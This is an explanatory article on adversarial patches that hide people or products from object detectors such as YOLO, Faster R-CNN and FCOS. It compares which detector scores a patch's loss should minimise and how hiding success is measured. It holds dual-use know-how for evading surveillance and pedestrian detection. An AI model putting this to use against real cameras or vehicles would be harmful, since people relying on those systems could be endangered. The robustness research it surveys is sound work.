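# How detector design and the choice of loss decide whether a patch can hide an object

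## How a detector scores boxes and what a hiding patch changes

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles. Each rectangle has a class label, such as person or car, and a score between 0 and 1. Surveillance systems use detectors to raise an alarm when someone walks into view, and driving systems use them to find pedestrians.

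A hiding patch is a printed or digital pattern on an object that stops a detector from reporting that object. Earlier attacks targeted stop signs, which all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) targeted people, whose clothes, poses and sizes vary much more, and hid a person from a detector with a small cardboard plate held in front of the body. How well a patch works depends on how the detector scores candidate boxes and which of those scores the patch's designer chose to lower.

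### One person in YOLOv2

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a one-stage detector, meaning that its network predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Thys and colleagues attacked its second version, YOLOv2, which Redmon and Farhadi (2016) describe in *YOLO9000*. The network takes a photograph scaled to 416 by 416 pixels and reduces it by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 by 13 cells. It predicts five boxes for each cell, each starting from a different typical shape, so a photograph of one person produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes.

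Each candidate box comes with three kinds of numbers:

- **Coordinates.** Four numbers fix the box's place and size. The horizontal centre, for example, is σ(t) + c, where c is the position of the cell, t is the network's raw output and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The centre therefore cannot leave its cell. The width is the starting width times e raised to another raw output.
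- **Objectness.** A fifth number scores whether the box holds any object at all, whatever its class.
- **Class probabilities.** There is one for each class the detector knows. With the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, a box has 25 numbers and a cell 125. These probabilities are conditional: if there is an object in the box, how likely is it to be a person?

Objectness also reflects how well the box fits. Redmon and Farhadi train it to match the probability of an object multiplied by the intersection over union (IoU) of the box and the object. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box that cuts off a person's legs should get a lower objectness than one that frames the whole body.

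The score that counts in the end is the confidence. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, the paper on the first YOLO, obtain it by multiplying the two scores, and YOLOv2 keeps the rule:

confidence = objectness × class probability

Suppose the best box on our person has an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.95. Its confidence is the product of the two, about 0.86. If the objectness falls to 0.3, the confidence drops to about 0.29, even though the person probability is still 0.95. The detector discards all boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used, it would keep the box at 0.86 but discard it at 0.29.

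Several neighbouring boxes usually pass the threshold for the same person. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much.

### The same person in Faster R-CNN

A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies each one. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), scores nine boxes, in three sizes and three aspect ratios, at every position on a grid of image features. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 60 by 40 positions and so about 20,000 candidate boxes.

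The RPN's objectness score separates objects from background but does not distinguish a person from a bus. In training, a box counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated object is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every annotated object is below 0.3. Several boxes around one person can therefore count as objects, and the RPN learns to score all of them high. A first round of NMS cuts the 20,000 boxes to about 2,000, and the detector passes the top-ranked ones (300 in many of the paper's tests) to the second stage as proposals.

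The second-stage head examines the features inside each proposal, assigns the proposal to a class or to background, and refines the box. The detector then applies a threshold to the head's class scores and runs NMS again. In Faster R-CNN, objectness therefore determines which boxes the head classifies, whereas in YOLOv2 it is a factor in the final confidence.

### Optimizing a patch

Patch optimization adjusts the pixels of the patch and keeps the detector's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine a network's output. Thys and colleagues first run the detector over photographs of people to get a box around each person. They paste the current patch into those boxes, with random changes of size, angle and brightness, and run the detector again. The loss, the quantity to reduce, is the score the detector still gives the people.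 Because every step from patch to score is differentiable, they can compute how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer changes the pixels to lower it, and the process repeats with other photographs.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, put the same procedure into a formula. Leaving out a small term that keeps the pattern smooth, it has this general form:

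minimize over P the average of L( S( R(I, P) ) )

P is the patch, I is an image from the training set, and R pastes the patch onto every detected person under random variations. S is the set of scores that the frozen detector gives its candidate boxes, and L turns those scores into one number. L is averaged over images and variations; Wu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs with people. This makes the patch universal, meaning that one pattern has to work on many people in many scenes. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that attacks computed for a single image are generally more effective, but a universal one needs no further access to the detector once it exists.

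Optimizing the patch requires access to the detector. An attack tested on the detector that supplied the scores is a white-box attack. Researchers measure transfer by testing the finished patch on a different detector.

### Hiding, relabelling and inventing objects

An attack can aim to cause several kinds of detector error. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish object vanishing, which is hiding, from miscategorization, where the box stays but gets a false label, and from fabrication, where the detector reports objects that do not exist. *Overload* (2023) lists a fourth goal, moving the box to the wrong place. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes hiding as an attack that makes the detector miss more objects, which lowers its recall, the share of objects it finds.

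In practice, hiding and relabelling overlap. When Thys and colleagues included the class probability in the loss, one of their patches came to look like a teddy bear, and the class "teddy bear" seemed to overpower "person" in the detector's output. This works as well as hiding against an alarm that responds only to people, but a car that brakes for any obstacle would still detect a box and brake. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) therefore measures hiding and altering separately. Its hiding rate covers products that disappear, while its altering rate requires that the original product disappears and the attacker's chosen class appears.

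### Why a detector is hard to silence

An image classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack only has to change that answer. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) points out that a detector also predicts whether an object is there, and a hiding attack has to defeat that prediction. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) add in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that detectors process a whole scene and can use an object's surroundings, which a patch on the object doesn't change.

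The number of candidate boxes is probably the greater obstacle. Wu and colleagues estimate that hundreds or thousands of them usually overlap a single object. If the patch suppresses the best one, NMS selects another for the person. To erase the person, the patch must leave every overlapping box below the threshold. The count varies with the detector and the image size. YOLOv2 has 845 boxes in total at 416 pixels and 2,000 at the 640 pixels that Wu and colleagues used, and Faster R-CNN has ten times that number.

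Suppose 200 boxes could each report a person, and a patch has a 99% chance of defeating any one of them. If the boxes failed independently, the patch would defeat all 200 only about 13% of the time. Published patches do far better than this, probably because the boxes are not independent. Neighbouring boxes get their scores from largely the same image features, so a pattern that disturbs those features lowers many scores at once. The objectness maps that Wu and colleagues print fit this explanation, because they show the patch lowering scores across the area where the person stands. On YOLOv2, their patch lowered average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 63.6 to 10.7. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, so simply covering part of the person accounts for some of the drop.

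### Recall, average precision and success rate

To measure any of this, researchers match the predicted boxes with the ground truth, the list of boxes they accept as correct. A prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a ground-truth box reaches a limit, usually 0.5. Other predictions are false positives, and an object without a match is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

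precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Computing recall requires a fixed detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, Thys and colleagues report a recall of 100% without a patch, 87.14% with a patch of random noise and 26.46% with their best patch.

Average precision (AP) does not rely on a fixed threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, recorded as the threshold is lowered step by step. A lower AP under attack means a stronger patch. AP depends on how the boxes rank, so it is 100% if all the correct boxes rank above all the wrong ones and no object is missed, however low the scores are. Many papers report mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP over classes, IoU limits or both, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the definitions differ. For example, *Higher-Order Adversarial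 Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages the AP for persons over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The higher limits require a tight fit, so even a patch that only shifts the boxes lowers this figure.

The attack success rate again uses a fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues define it as the share of objects correctly detected before the attack that are missing from the predictions afterwards.

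These measures can contradict each other. For example, a test might compare two patches on four people, with a detection threshold of 0.5. With patch A, the detector draws a correct box around each person, but with confidences between 0.3 and 0.45, and it draws no other boxes. With patch B, it draws a correct box around each person with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. It also draws a smaller box over each torso, with a confidence around 0.9 and an IoU of only 0.4 with the person.

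| | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Success rate at 0.5 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4, below the threshold | none | 100% | 100% |
| Patch B | 4, above the threshold | 4, ranked first | 0% | about 37% |

Patch A hides everybody at the chosen threshold and leaves AP untouched, because a lower threshold would recover all four people without a single error. Patch B hides nobody. Its AP is low because the four wrong boxes come first in the ranking, so precision is 1/5 when the first correct box arrives, then 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, and the average of these is 0.37. (Some benchmarks smooth the curve first and would give 50%.)

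Real patches can behave like patch B. Wu and colleagues photographed people in shirts with adversarial patterns and found the effect most pronounced in AP, because the people the detector did find tended to get several fragmentary boxes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which mAP falls almost to zero while no person goes completely undetected. The paper also compares two patches optimized on YOLOv4 and tested on YOLOv3, one made with an earlier method called T-SEA and the other with the paper's own method. The T-SEA patch lowered mAP further (28.32 against 30.56), but the other patch had a higher success rate (54.36% against 52.45%). Both gaps are only about two points, so neither patch is clearly stronger, but reporting only one of the metrics would have made one patch look better.

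Papers also define success rate differently. Cao and colleagues object that the usual version counts a person as hidden when a box covers half the body, although a car would brake for that box. Wu and colleagues call this a partial success and reserve "success" for a person with no box at all. Cao and colleagues instead propose counting an image as a success if it contains at least one person whom no predicted box touches. One such person is enough for the whole image, so this rate can be higher than the usual one. For a T-SEA patch optimized on YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv5, it was 45.65%, compared with 39.58% for the usual rate. For patches that create false boxes, *DisPatch* (2025) defines success as at least one wrong box with a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch.

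Whether an attack appears to hide an object also depends on the confidence threshold. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), which uses pixel noise instead of patches, shows an attacked image in which the detector finds nothing at a threshold of 0.50 but still finds objects, inaccurately, at 0.25. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection in aerial images, avoids choosing a threshold by reporting the mean confidence on the true objects, along with AP to account for false positives.

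### When the clean result is 100% by construction

Thys and colleagues run YOLOv2 on the unpatched photographs and treat its boxes as the ground truth, as Cao and colleagues do with their detectors. Every box on a clean image then matches itself with an IoU of 1, so there are no misses. Any weaker boxes that appear at a lower threshold rank behind the correct ones, so the clean AP is 100% however good or bad the detector is. The test therefore leaves out people the detector misses without a patch, and it counts the detector's false alarms on clean images as objects to hide.

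This isolates the effect of the patch and saves the researchers from annotating images, but it makes results from different studies hard to compare. Wu and colleagues score their detectors against the annotations of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and their YOLOv2 has an AP of 63.6 before any attack. An AP of 50 under attack would be a loss of about 14 points in their set-up and 50 points in that of Thys and colleagues, where the starting AP is 100.

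## Minimizing objectness, class probability or their product

YOLOv2 computes a box's confidence by multiplying objectness by class probability, so a patch can remove the box by lowering either score far enough or both by a smaller amount. Researchers have built patches to minimize objectness, class probability or their product, and have reached different conclusions about which option hides objects best.

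### The three losses and their gradients

For a single box, let o be the objectness, c the person probability and s = o × c the confidence. The three candidate losses are o, c and s. A full loss also needs a rule for combining scores across boxes, such as taking the highest score in the image.

The network does not output o and c directly. It outputs a raw number for each, called a logit, which the sigmoid function σ turns into the score. A logit of 2 becomes 0.88, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. A patch works by shifting the logits, so what matters is how fast each loss changes when a logit moves. This rate is the gradient, or the "pull" of the loss on that logit. Since the slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), the pulls are:

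| Loss | Pull on the objectness logit | Pull on the class logit | Values at o = c = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness, o | o(1 − o) | 0 | 0.105 and 0 |
| Class probability, c | 0 | c(1 − c) | 0 and 0.105 |
| Product, o × c | c × o(1 − o) | o × c(1 − c) | 0.092 and 0.092 |

The product loss has a gradient on both logits, but each gradient is multiplied by the other score, so it shrinks as that score falls. If the objectness has dropped to 0.1 while the person probability is still 0.88, the class loss would have a gradient of 0.105 on the class logit, and the product loss would have about a tenth of that. The product loss therefore does little to lower the class score of a box that low objectness has already removed.

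When the loss is a sum of the scores rather than their product, lowering one score does not shrink the loss gradient with respect to the other. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a weighted sum of class probability, objectness and the IoU between the predicted box and the original one.

The product loss also pulls harder on whichever score is already lower, because the ratio of its pull on objectness (o) to its pull on class probability (c) is (1 − o) to (1 − c). If a box starts with an objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.99, the pull on objectness is 20 times the pull on class. At first, the product loss then acts almost like the objectness loss. How much the choice of loss matters therefore depends partly on the scores the detector gives before the attack.

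### How far the scores have to move

Take a box with both logits at 2, so that o = c = 0.88 and s = 0.78. The detection threshold is 0.4.

- **Lowering objectness alone.** With c fixed at 0.88, o has to fall to 0.45, which corresponds to a logit of about −0.2. The shift is about 2.2. Lowering the class probability alone takes the same shift.
- **Lowering both equally.** Each score has to fall to 0.63, the square root of 0.4, which corresponds to a logit of about 0.5. The shift is about 1.5 for each logit.

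Which route is shorter depends on how one measures it. The two equal shifts add up to 2.9, more than the 2.18 for objectness alone, but their straight-line distance is 2.06, which is slightly less. The required shifts also depend on the starting scores. For the box with an objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.99, objectness alone needs a shift of 1.8 and class probability alone needs 4.6.

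Neither measure shows how hard it actually is to reduce the loss, because the optimizer changes pixels and each pixel affects both logits. Suppose making one pixel slightly redder lowers the objectness logit by 0.02. If it also lowers the class logit by 0.02, the product loss falls by about 0.0037, compared with 0.0021 for the objectness loss. If it instead raises the class logit by 0.03, the product loss rises and the optimizer moves the pixel the other way, even though making it redder would still lower the objectness loss.

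Minimizing the product therefore has an advantage when the same pixels lower both scores, while minimizing objectness alone has an advantage when the two scores conflict. Which case applies depends on what the network has learned, so the algebra is not enough to determine which loss works better.

### Softmax scores and class switching

The calculation above assumes that each class has its own sigmoid, as in YOLOv3. YOLOv2 instead uses a softmax, which raises e to the power of each class logit and divides each result by their sum. The class probabilities of a box therefore add up to 1, so the person probability can fall only if the probability of another class rises.

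Suppose a detector with the 80 classes of COCO gives a box a person probability of 0.90 and a teddy bear probability of 0.06, with the other 78 classes sharing the remaining 0.04. The person probability falls when the person logit goes down or when a rival logit goes up. The rate at which it falls as a rival logit rises is the person probability times the rival's probability. This is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 for the teddy bear and less than 0.0005 for a typical class among the other 78. Raising the teddy bear logit therefore lowers the person probability over a hundred times faster than raising the logit of a typical other class, such as toaster. The teddy bear's rate grows as its probability rises, so a small initial lead can decide which class replaces person.

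Lowering the person probability does not always produce a false label. With an objectness of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.4, the detector reports a class only if its probability is above 0.44. If the person probability falls to 0.40 and the teddy bear probability rises to 0.55, the detector reports a teddy bear. If all the other classes share the lost probability evenly, each gets less than 0.01 and the box disappears. The gradient makes the first outcome more likely. YOLOv2 has no background class to absorb the lost probability, unlike the second-stage head of Faster R-CNN.

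### Thys and colleagues: objectness alone is strongest

Thys and colleagues compared all three losses on YOLOv2 trained on COCO. They optimized the patches on photographs from INRIA, a dataset of mostly full-body pedestrians, and measured recall on its test images. They randomly varied the patches in the same way during optimization and testing, and used a patch of random noise as the control.

| Patch | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 |
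|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Class probability only | 77.58% |
| Product | 39.31% |
| Objectness only | 26.46% |

The patch trained to minimize objectness alone hid almost three quarters of the people, while the patch trained to minimize class probability did less than 10 points better than noise. The objectness patch also gave the lowest AP, so its lead does not depend on the threshold of 0.4.

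The table gives one recall figure per loss, without repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, later trained ten patches on YOLOv3 that differed only in their random seed, and their success rates varied by up to 3.75 points. That experiment used a different detector and measure, but the gap of 13 points between objectness and the product is probably too large to be due to chance.

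The class loss did poorly even though the test favoured it by counting a relabelled person as a success. One possible reason is that the person probability started close to 1, where the softmax is almost flat. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the class loss is only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the objectness loss at an objectness of 0.8. This is a guess, since Thys and colleagues do not report the scores of individual boxes.

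The teddy bear patch came from the product loss. Thys and colleagues show two patches made with this loss under slightly different settings, but describe only one as resembling a teddy bear. The softmax explains why the class part of the loss could push a patch towards a particular rival class. It may also explain why the product did worse than objectness alone. A teddy bear is still an object, so the features that lower the person probability could keep the objectness high.

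Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer less well to detectors whose training data lacks the class it resembles. PASCAL VOC, for example, has no teddy bear class. They found the objectness patch less specific to any one class and expected it to avoid this problem. They did not test either expectation by comparing the three patches on other detectors.

### Patch of Invisibility: the product is stronger

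Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, reached the opposite conclusion. Minimizing objectness alone gave them worse results than minimizing the product, which they explain by saying that the product better captures the detector's overall confidence in a person. They show the comparison in plots but do not quantify the gap in the text.

Their attack adjusts a list of 120 numbers rather than individual pixels. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic pictures, turns the list into a patch. Without access to the detector's gradients, the attack tries random variations of the list, pastes each resulting patch onto people, and reads the detector's scores. It then moves the list towards the variations with a lower loss. With up to 110 variations per round and 1,000 rounds, this takes as many as 110,000 trials.

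The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Thys and colleagues | Lapid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | YOLOv2 | Tiny-YOLOv3, Tiny-YOLOv4, YOLOv5s, SSD and a transformer-based detector |
| Class scores | Softmax | Separate sigmoids in the three YOLO models |
| Patch | Free choice of pixels | Pictures from a GAN |
| Search | Gradients | Random variations, scores only |
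| Boxes in the loss | Highest score in the image | Sum over detected people |
| Evidence on the loss | Recall of 26.46% against 39.31% | Plots |

The class scores could account for part of the conflict. With separate sigmoids, the person probability can fall without any other class rising, so the product loss has less reason to turn a person into a teddy bear. (SSD and the transformer-based detector have no separate objectness score, so the comparison has a clear meaning only for the YOLO models.)

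The GAN could also give the product an advantage. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals, and an extra loss term steers the patch towards one of the ImageNet classes. A patch made to look like a dog already has features of a class other than person, which can help a class term lower the person probability. The same patch may be poor at lowering objectness because it shows an object.

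The lack of gradients might also matter. A random variation that lowers either score lowers the product, whereas an objectness loss changes only when objectness does. The product could therefore give the search more information about which variations help, but Lapid and colleagues did not test this.

They reran the attack of Thys and colleagues on their five detectors. It lowered AP further than their own best patches on all three YOLO models, for example to 8.4 compared with 23.2 on Tiny-YOLOv3, and to 25.6 compared with 28.6 on YOLOv5s. Their own patches did better on the other two detectors. We cannot tell from these figures which loss is better, because the two attacks also differ in gradient access and in the patches they can produce. The YOLO results do show that a product loss does not guarantee a stronger attack on those models.

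### A comparison on snacks and fruit

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* makes the most direct attempt to resolve the disagreement among earlier studies. It compares minimizing objectness, class probability and their product on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The researchers trained both detectors on 21 kinds of snacks and, separately, on 10 kinds of fruit. They optimized the pixels of each patch freely, with full access to the detectors' gradients.

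Minimizing the product of objectness and class probability had the strongest effect in all cases. Of the two single scores, minimizing objectness worked on YOLOv5 and minimizing class probability worked on Faster R-CNN. The researchers show the differences in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text.

Minimizing the product worked best here with gradients and without a GAN, so neither the gradient-free search nor the GAN in *Patch of Invisibility* is necessary for that result. The difference between softmax and sigmoid remains a possible explanation, because YOLOv5 uses sigmoids. Faster R-CNN uses a softmax, but probability can move to its background class.

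The class loss also differs between the two studies. Thys and colleagues lowered the probability of one class, person, while the researchers in the store study lowered the highest probability among all classes, because they wanted the product to disappear under any label. A patch that made the detector label crisps as chocolate would have lowered the first kind of loss but not the second. The store study's class loss therefore discourages switching between classes, which may have made the product loss less effective on YOLOv2.

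The researchers attribute the split to how the two detectors are built. They say that YOLOv5 uses objectness to determine whether there is an object, so changing the class score may not be enough when objectness is high. They also say that Faster R-CNN processes each region again to determine its class, so lowering objectness may not be enough there. Their explanation for Faster R-CNN fits how a two-stage detector works, but their explanation for YOLOv5 is incomplete. YOLOv5 multiplies the two scores, so a low class probability removes a box just as surely as a low objectness. A more likely reason is that the patch can shift one logit more easily than the other.

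The evidence for Faster R-CNN is also weaker than "all cases" suggests. On the snack images, random noise alone hid 65.7% of the items from it, and the best patch with the product loss hid 81.5%, which leaves about 16 points in which the losses could differ. On YOLOv5, noise hid 33.6% and the best patch with that loss hid 91.1%.

### What other studies chose, and whether they tested it

Pavlitskaya and colleagues wanted a patch that could suppress every object in an image without having to lie on any of them. They considered the three parts of YOLOv3's training loss: classification, box location and confidence, which they equate with objectness. In preliminary experiments the confidence part had the largest effect on the attack, so they minimized the objectness scores. They do not report the data from these experiments or mention testing the product of objectness and class probability.

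Their aim also favors minimizing objectness, because they compare the number of objects detected with the patch to the number detected with a plain white patch, whatever the labels. A dog detected as a cat still counts, so class switching doesn't improve their result, although it lowers recall in a test for people.

Two papers by overlapping teams minimize the product. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) minimizes it for the box with the highest combined score, and *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) minimizes its average over the detected objects. The reason given in both is that low objectness stops the detector from finding the object, and a low class probability makes it mistake a person for something else, such as a dog. Neither paper tests the product against objectness or class probability alone. *DAP* includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method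 to see what each contributes, but it removes the whole detection loss at once. The resulting patch resembles its target picture and has no noticeable effect on the detector.

*AdvART* lists its results next to those of the attack by Thys and colleagues, and which attack is stronger depends on the detector. On YOLOv2, the older attack lowered mAP to 2.13%, compared with 20.8% for *AdvART*. On YOLOv3, *AdvART* was stronger, lowering mAP to 15.82% compared with 22.51% for the older attack. However, an *AdvART* patch also has to look like a chosen work of art, which restricts its pixels, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the loss.

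Objectness alone is the most common choice among the nine earlier methods that Cao and colleagues list. Four methods minimize it, two minimize the product, one minimizes class probability alone, and one minimizes a combination of class probability and IoU. For the ninth, Thys and colleagues tried objectness, class probability and their product. Cao and colleagues trace the popularity of objectness to that first comparison. If they are right, much of the later practice is based on a single experiment with YOLOv2, and the number of papers using objectness is not independent evidence for it.

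Recent work still leaves open which score to minimize. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 94 patches from 13 attack methods to test defences, and they describe the usual loss as object or class confidence.

### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

Cao and colleagues' loss multiplies objectness and person probability by a third factor, the IoU between the predicted box and the largest person in the image. The gradient through each factor is scaled by the other two, so a box that barely overlaps the person has almost no influence on the patch.

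They compared this loss with three reduced versions, all optimized on YOLOv3: class probability times IoU, objectness times IoU, and IoU alone. Averaged over other detectors, the full product was best on every measure. IoU alone failed in a pilot experiment because it brought the overlap down to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person.

This supports using both scores, but the comparison does not include objectness alone or the plain product without IoU. The versions also select their ten candidate boxes differently. The class version takes the boxes with the highest class probability, the objectness version those with the highest objectness, and the full version those with the highest product, so some of the gain may come from better box selection.

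Cao and colleagues also compared their complete method with T-SEA, which minimizes objectness. When each patch was tested on the detector used to optimize it, their patches gave a lower mAP than T-SEA's on all eight detectors, by 1.2 to 19.2 points. On YOLOv2, where Thys and colleagues had found that minimizing objectness worked better, mAP was 12.83 with the new method and 20.71 with T-SEA. However, the new method also pads some training images so that people appear smaller, and the test images came from datasets that neither method had used for optimization. The result shows that a loss containing the product can beat an objectness-based attack on YOLOv2, but not how much of the gain comes from the class probability.

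*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contains an ablation that removes a classification loss from patches optimized jointly on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Without the classification loss | 23.32 | 34.23 | 30.29 |

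Removing the term made almost no difference on YOLOv5, weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN by 5 points and slightly strengthened it on SSD. This matches the snack and fruit experiments, where class probability mattered more for Faster R-CNN than for YOLOv5. The match is tentative because the paper describes the term as aligning the patch with a target class, which may not be the same as lowering the probability of the object's own class.

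*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) combines a loss on detection confidence with one that disrupts the boxes and one that targets NMS. Removing any of the three weakened the attack on YOLOv5, but the ablation treats confidence as a single term, so it does not compare minimizing objectness with minimizing class probability.

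## Detectors without a separate objectness score

Minimizing objectness is an option only against detectors that compute it. YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 do, and so does the first stage of Faster R-CNN. SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS, DETR and the YOLO models from YOLOv8 onward have no separate objectness score. To hide a person from these detectors, a patch has to lower the score for the class "person" or, in FCOS, the product of that score and centerness, a measure of how close a location is to the object's center.

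### How each detector scores a box

| Detector | Confidence for "person" | What a hiding loss must lower | Does another class have to rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Softmax over the classes and "background" | Person probability | No, background can rise instead |
| DETR | Softmax over the classes and "no object" | Person probability | No, "no object" can rise instead |
| RetinaNet | Separate sigmoid for each class | Person score | No |
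| YOLOv8 and its successors | Separate sigmoid for each class | Person score | No |
| FCOS | Sigmoid class score × centre-ness | Person score, centre-ness or their product | No |

SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016, uses a softmax as YOLOv2 does, but includes background as a class. Suppose it gives a box a person probability of 0.90 and a background probability of 0.07, while the other 19 classes of PASCAL VOC share the remaining 0.03. The person probability falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063 as the background logit rises, but at only about 0.0014 as the logit of a typical other class rises. Raising the background logit is therefore about 44 times as effective at lowering the person probability, so a loss that minimises that probability will probably make the box disappear. If "dog" had the 0.07 and background only 0.01, the same loss would tend to produce a false label.

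DETR, a transformer-based detector from 2020, makes a fixed number of predictions per image, 100 in its standard form. Training matches each annotated object to one prediction and trains the rest to output "no object". Most photographs contain far fewer than 100 objects, so "no object" is the most common output and is likely to gain the probability that a patch takes from "person". As with SSD, the outcome for a particular person depends on which class ranks second to "person".

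RetinaNet and YOLOv8 have no background class and treat a box as background when all its class scores are low. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that YOLOv8 discards objectness and reports an object only if its class score reaches 0.25. Because each class has its own sigmoid, a loss on the person score neither rewards nor penalizes a high score for another class. If the features that lower the person score happen to raise the dog score to 0.6, the detector reports a dog. Minimizing the highest score among all classes, as in the store study, would discourage this.

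With a single score per class, the attacker no longer has to choose between objectness, class probability and their product, but can still choose between the score and its logit. A loss on the score has almost no gradient while the score is close to 1, so the patch improves slowly at first. A loss on the logit has a gradient of 1 at any value. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses the logits for YOLOv10.

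FCOS is the exception because it still multiplies two scores. It predicts a box from each position on its feature grid, without starting from preset box shapes, and then multiplies the class score by the centre-ness of that position. (Some later versions take the square root of the product.) If a position lies at distances l, r, t and b from the left, right, top and bottom of the object's box, its centre-ness is

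√( min(l, r) ÷ max(l, r) × min(t, b) ÷ max(t, b) )

Centre-ness is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 at the edges. For a person 60 pixels wide, a position halfway up the body and 15 pixels from the left side has a centre-ness of √(15/45), or about 0.58. Multiplying this by a class score of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.52, compared with 0.9 at the centre.

FCOS learns to predict centre-ness, so a patch can change the prediction without moving the person. The detector multiplies centre-ness by the class score to get its confidence. If the class score at the centre stays at 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the patch has to bring the predicted centre-ness below 0.56. That lowers the confidence of every class by the same factor, so it cannot change the label from person to dog. YOLO's objectness has the same effect, but FCOS learns centre-ness only from positions inside annotated objects, so a high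 value on an empty stretch of road doesn't indicate that something is there.

### What papers mean by "objectness"

Wu and colleagues say they minimize objectness on every detector they attack, but by objectness they mean the RPN's score for Faster R-CNN and the strength of the person class for one-stage detectors. Their YOLOv2 patch is therefore not evidence for Thys and colleagues' approach of minimizing YOLOv2's objectness output alone.

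A patch that lowers the RPN's score makes a region less likely to reach the second stage and be detected under any label, while one that lowers the person score can still leave a box with a different label.

Later papers still use the word "objectness" for detectors that have no separate objectness score. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) summarizes the patches of Wu and colleagues as suppressing objectness, without separating the two meanings. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* has an "objectness" term in its loss, but computes it from class logits because YOLOv10 has no objectness score. Cao and colleagues' loss formula includes an objectness score for every detector, although they also optimize patches on SSD, which has none. To compare two "objectness" losses, one therefore has to check which output each loss lowers on each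 detector.

### FCOS, posters and shirts

Wu and colleagues photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations, with each poster at two heights and two distances from the camera. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector in these tests. It failed against the poster optimized on YOLOv2, which is puzzling because the researchers had not optimized any patch on FCOS or any other detector without preset boxes.

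They suggest that centre-ness may be the reason, because a poster covers the pixels at the centre of the person. Their own controls count against this explanation. A white poster, a crop from a painting by Seurat and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down all cover much the same part of the body, yet none of them deceived FCOS. Covering the centre is therefore not enough, and the pattern on the poster must matter.

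Centre-ness could still be involved if the adversarial pattern lowers it more than a blank surface does. Testing this would require recording the class score and centre-ness separately for each poster, but the published charts show only AP and success rates. The backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, is a less likely cause because the FCOS model in the study uses the same type of backbone as the Faster R-CNN model that was most robust to the posters.

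The shirt results further weaken the centre-ness explanation. Wu and colleagues photographed a person in shirts with adversarial patterns at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. The shirts also covered the centre of the body, but FCOS was quite robust to them. The researchers suggest that shirts look more like the clothing in the training photographs than posters do. This is plausible, but the other detectors also trained on COCO photographs, so it doesn't explain why FCOS in particular did so much better against shirts than against posters.

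The comparison between posters and shirts is also loose. Each poster was photographed 60 times and each shirt 40 times, at different numbers of locations, and shirts fold, unlike posters. The reversal may come partly from these differences. The results do show that the scoring formula alone isn't enough to predict how vulnerable FCOS is.

### Driving a YOLOv8 score below 0.05

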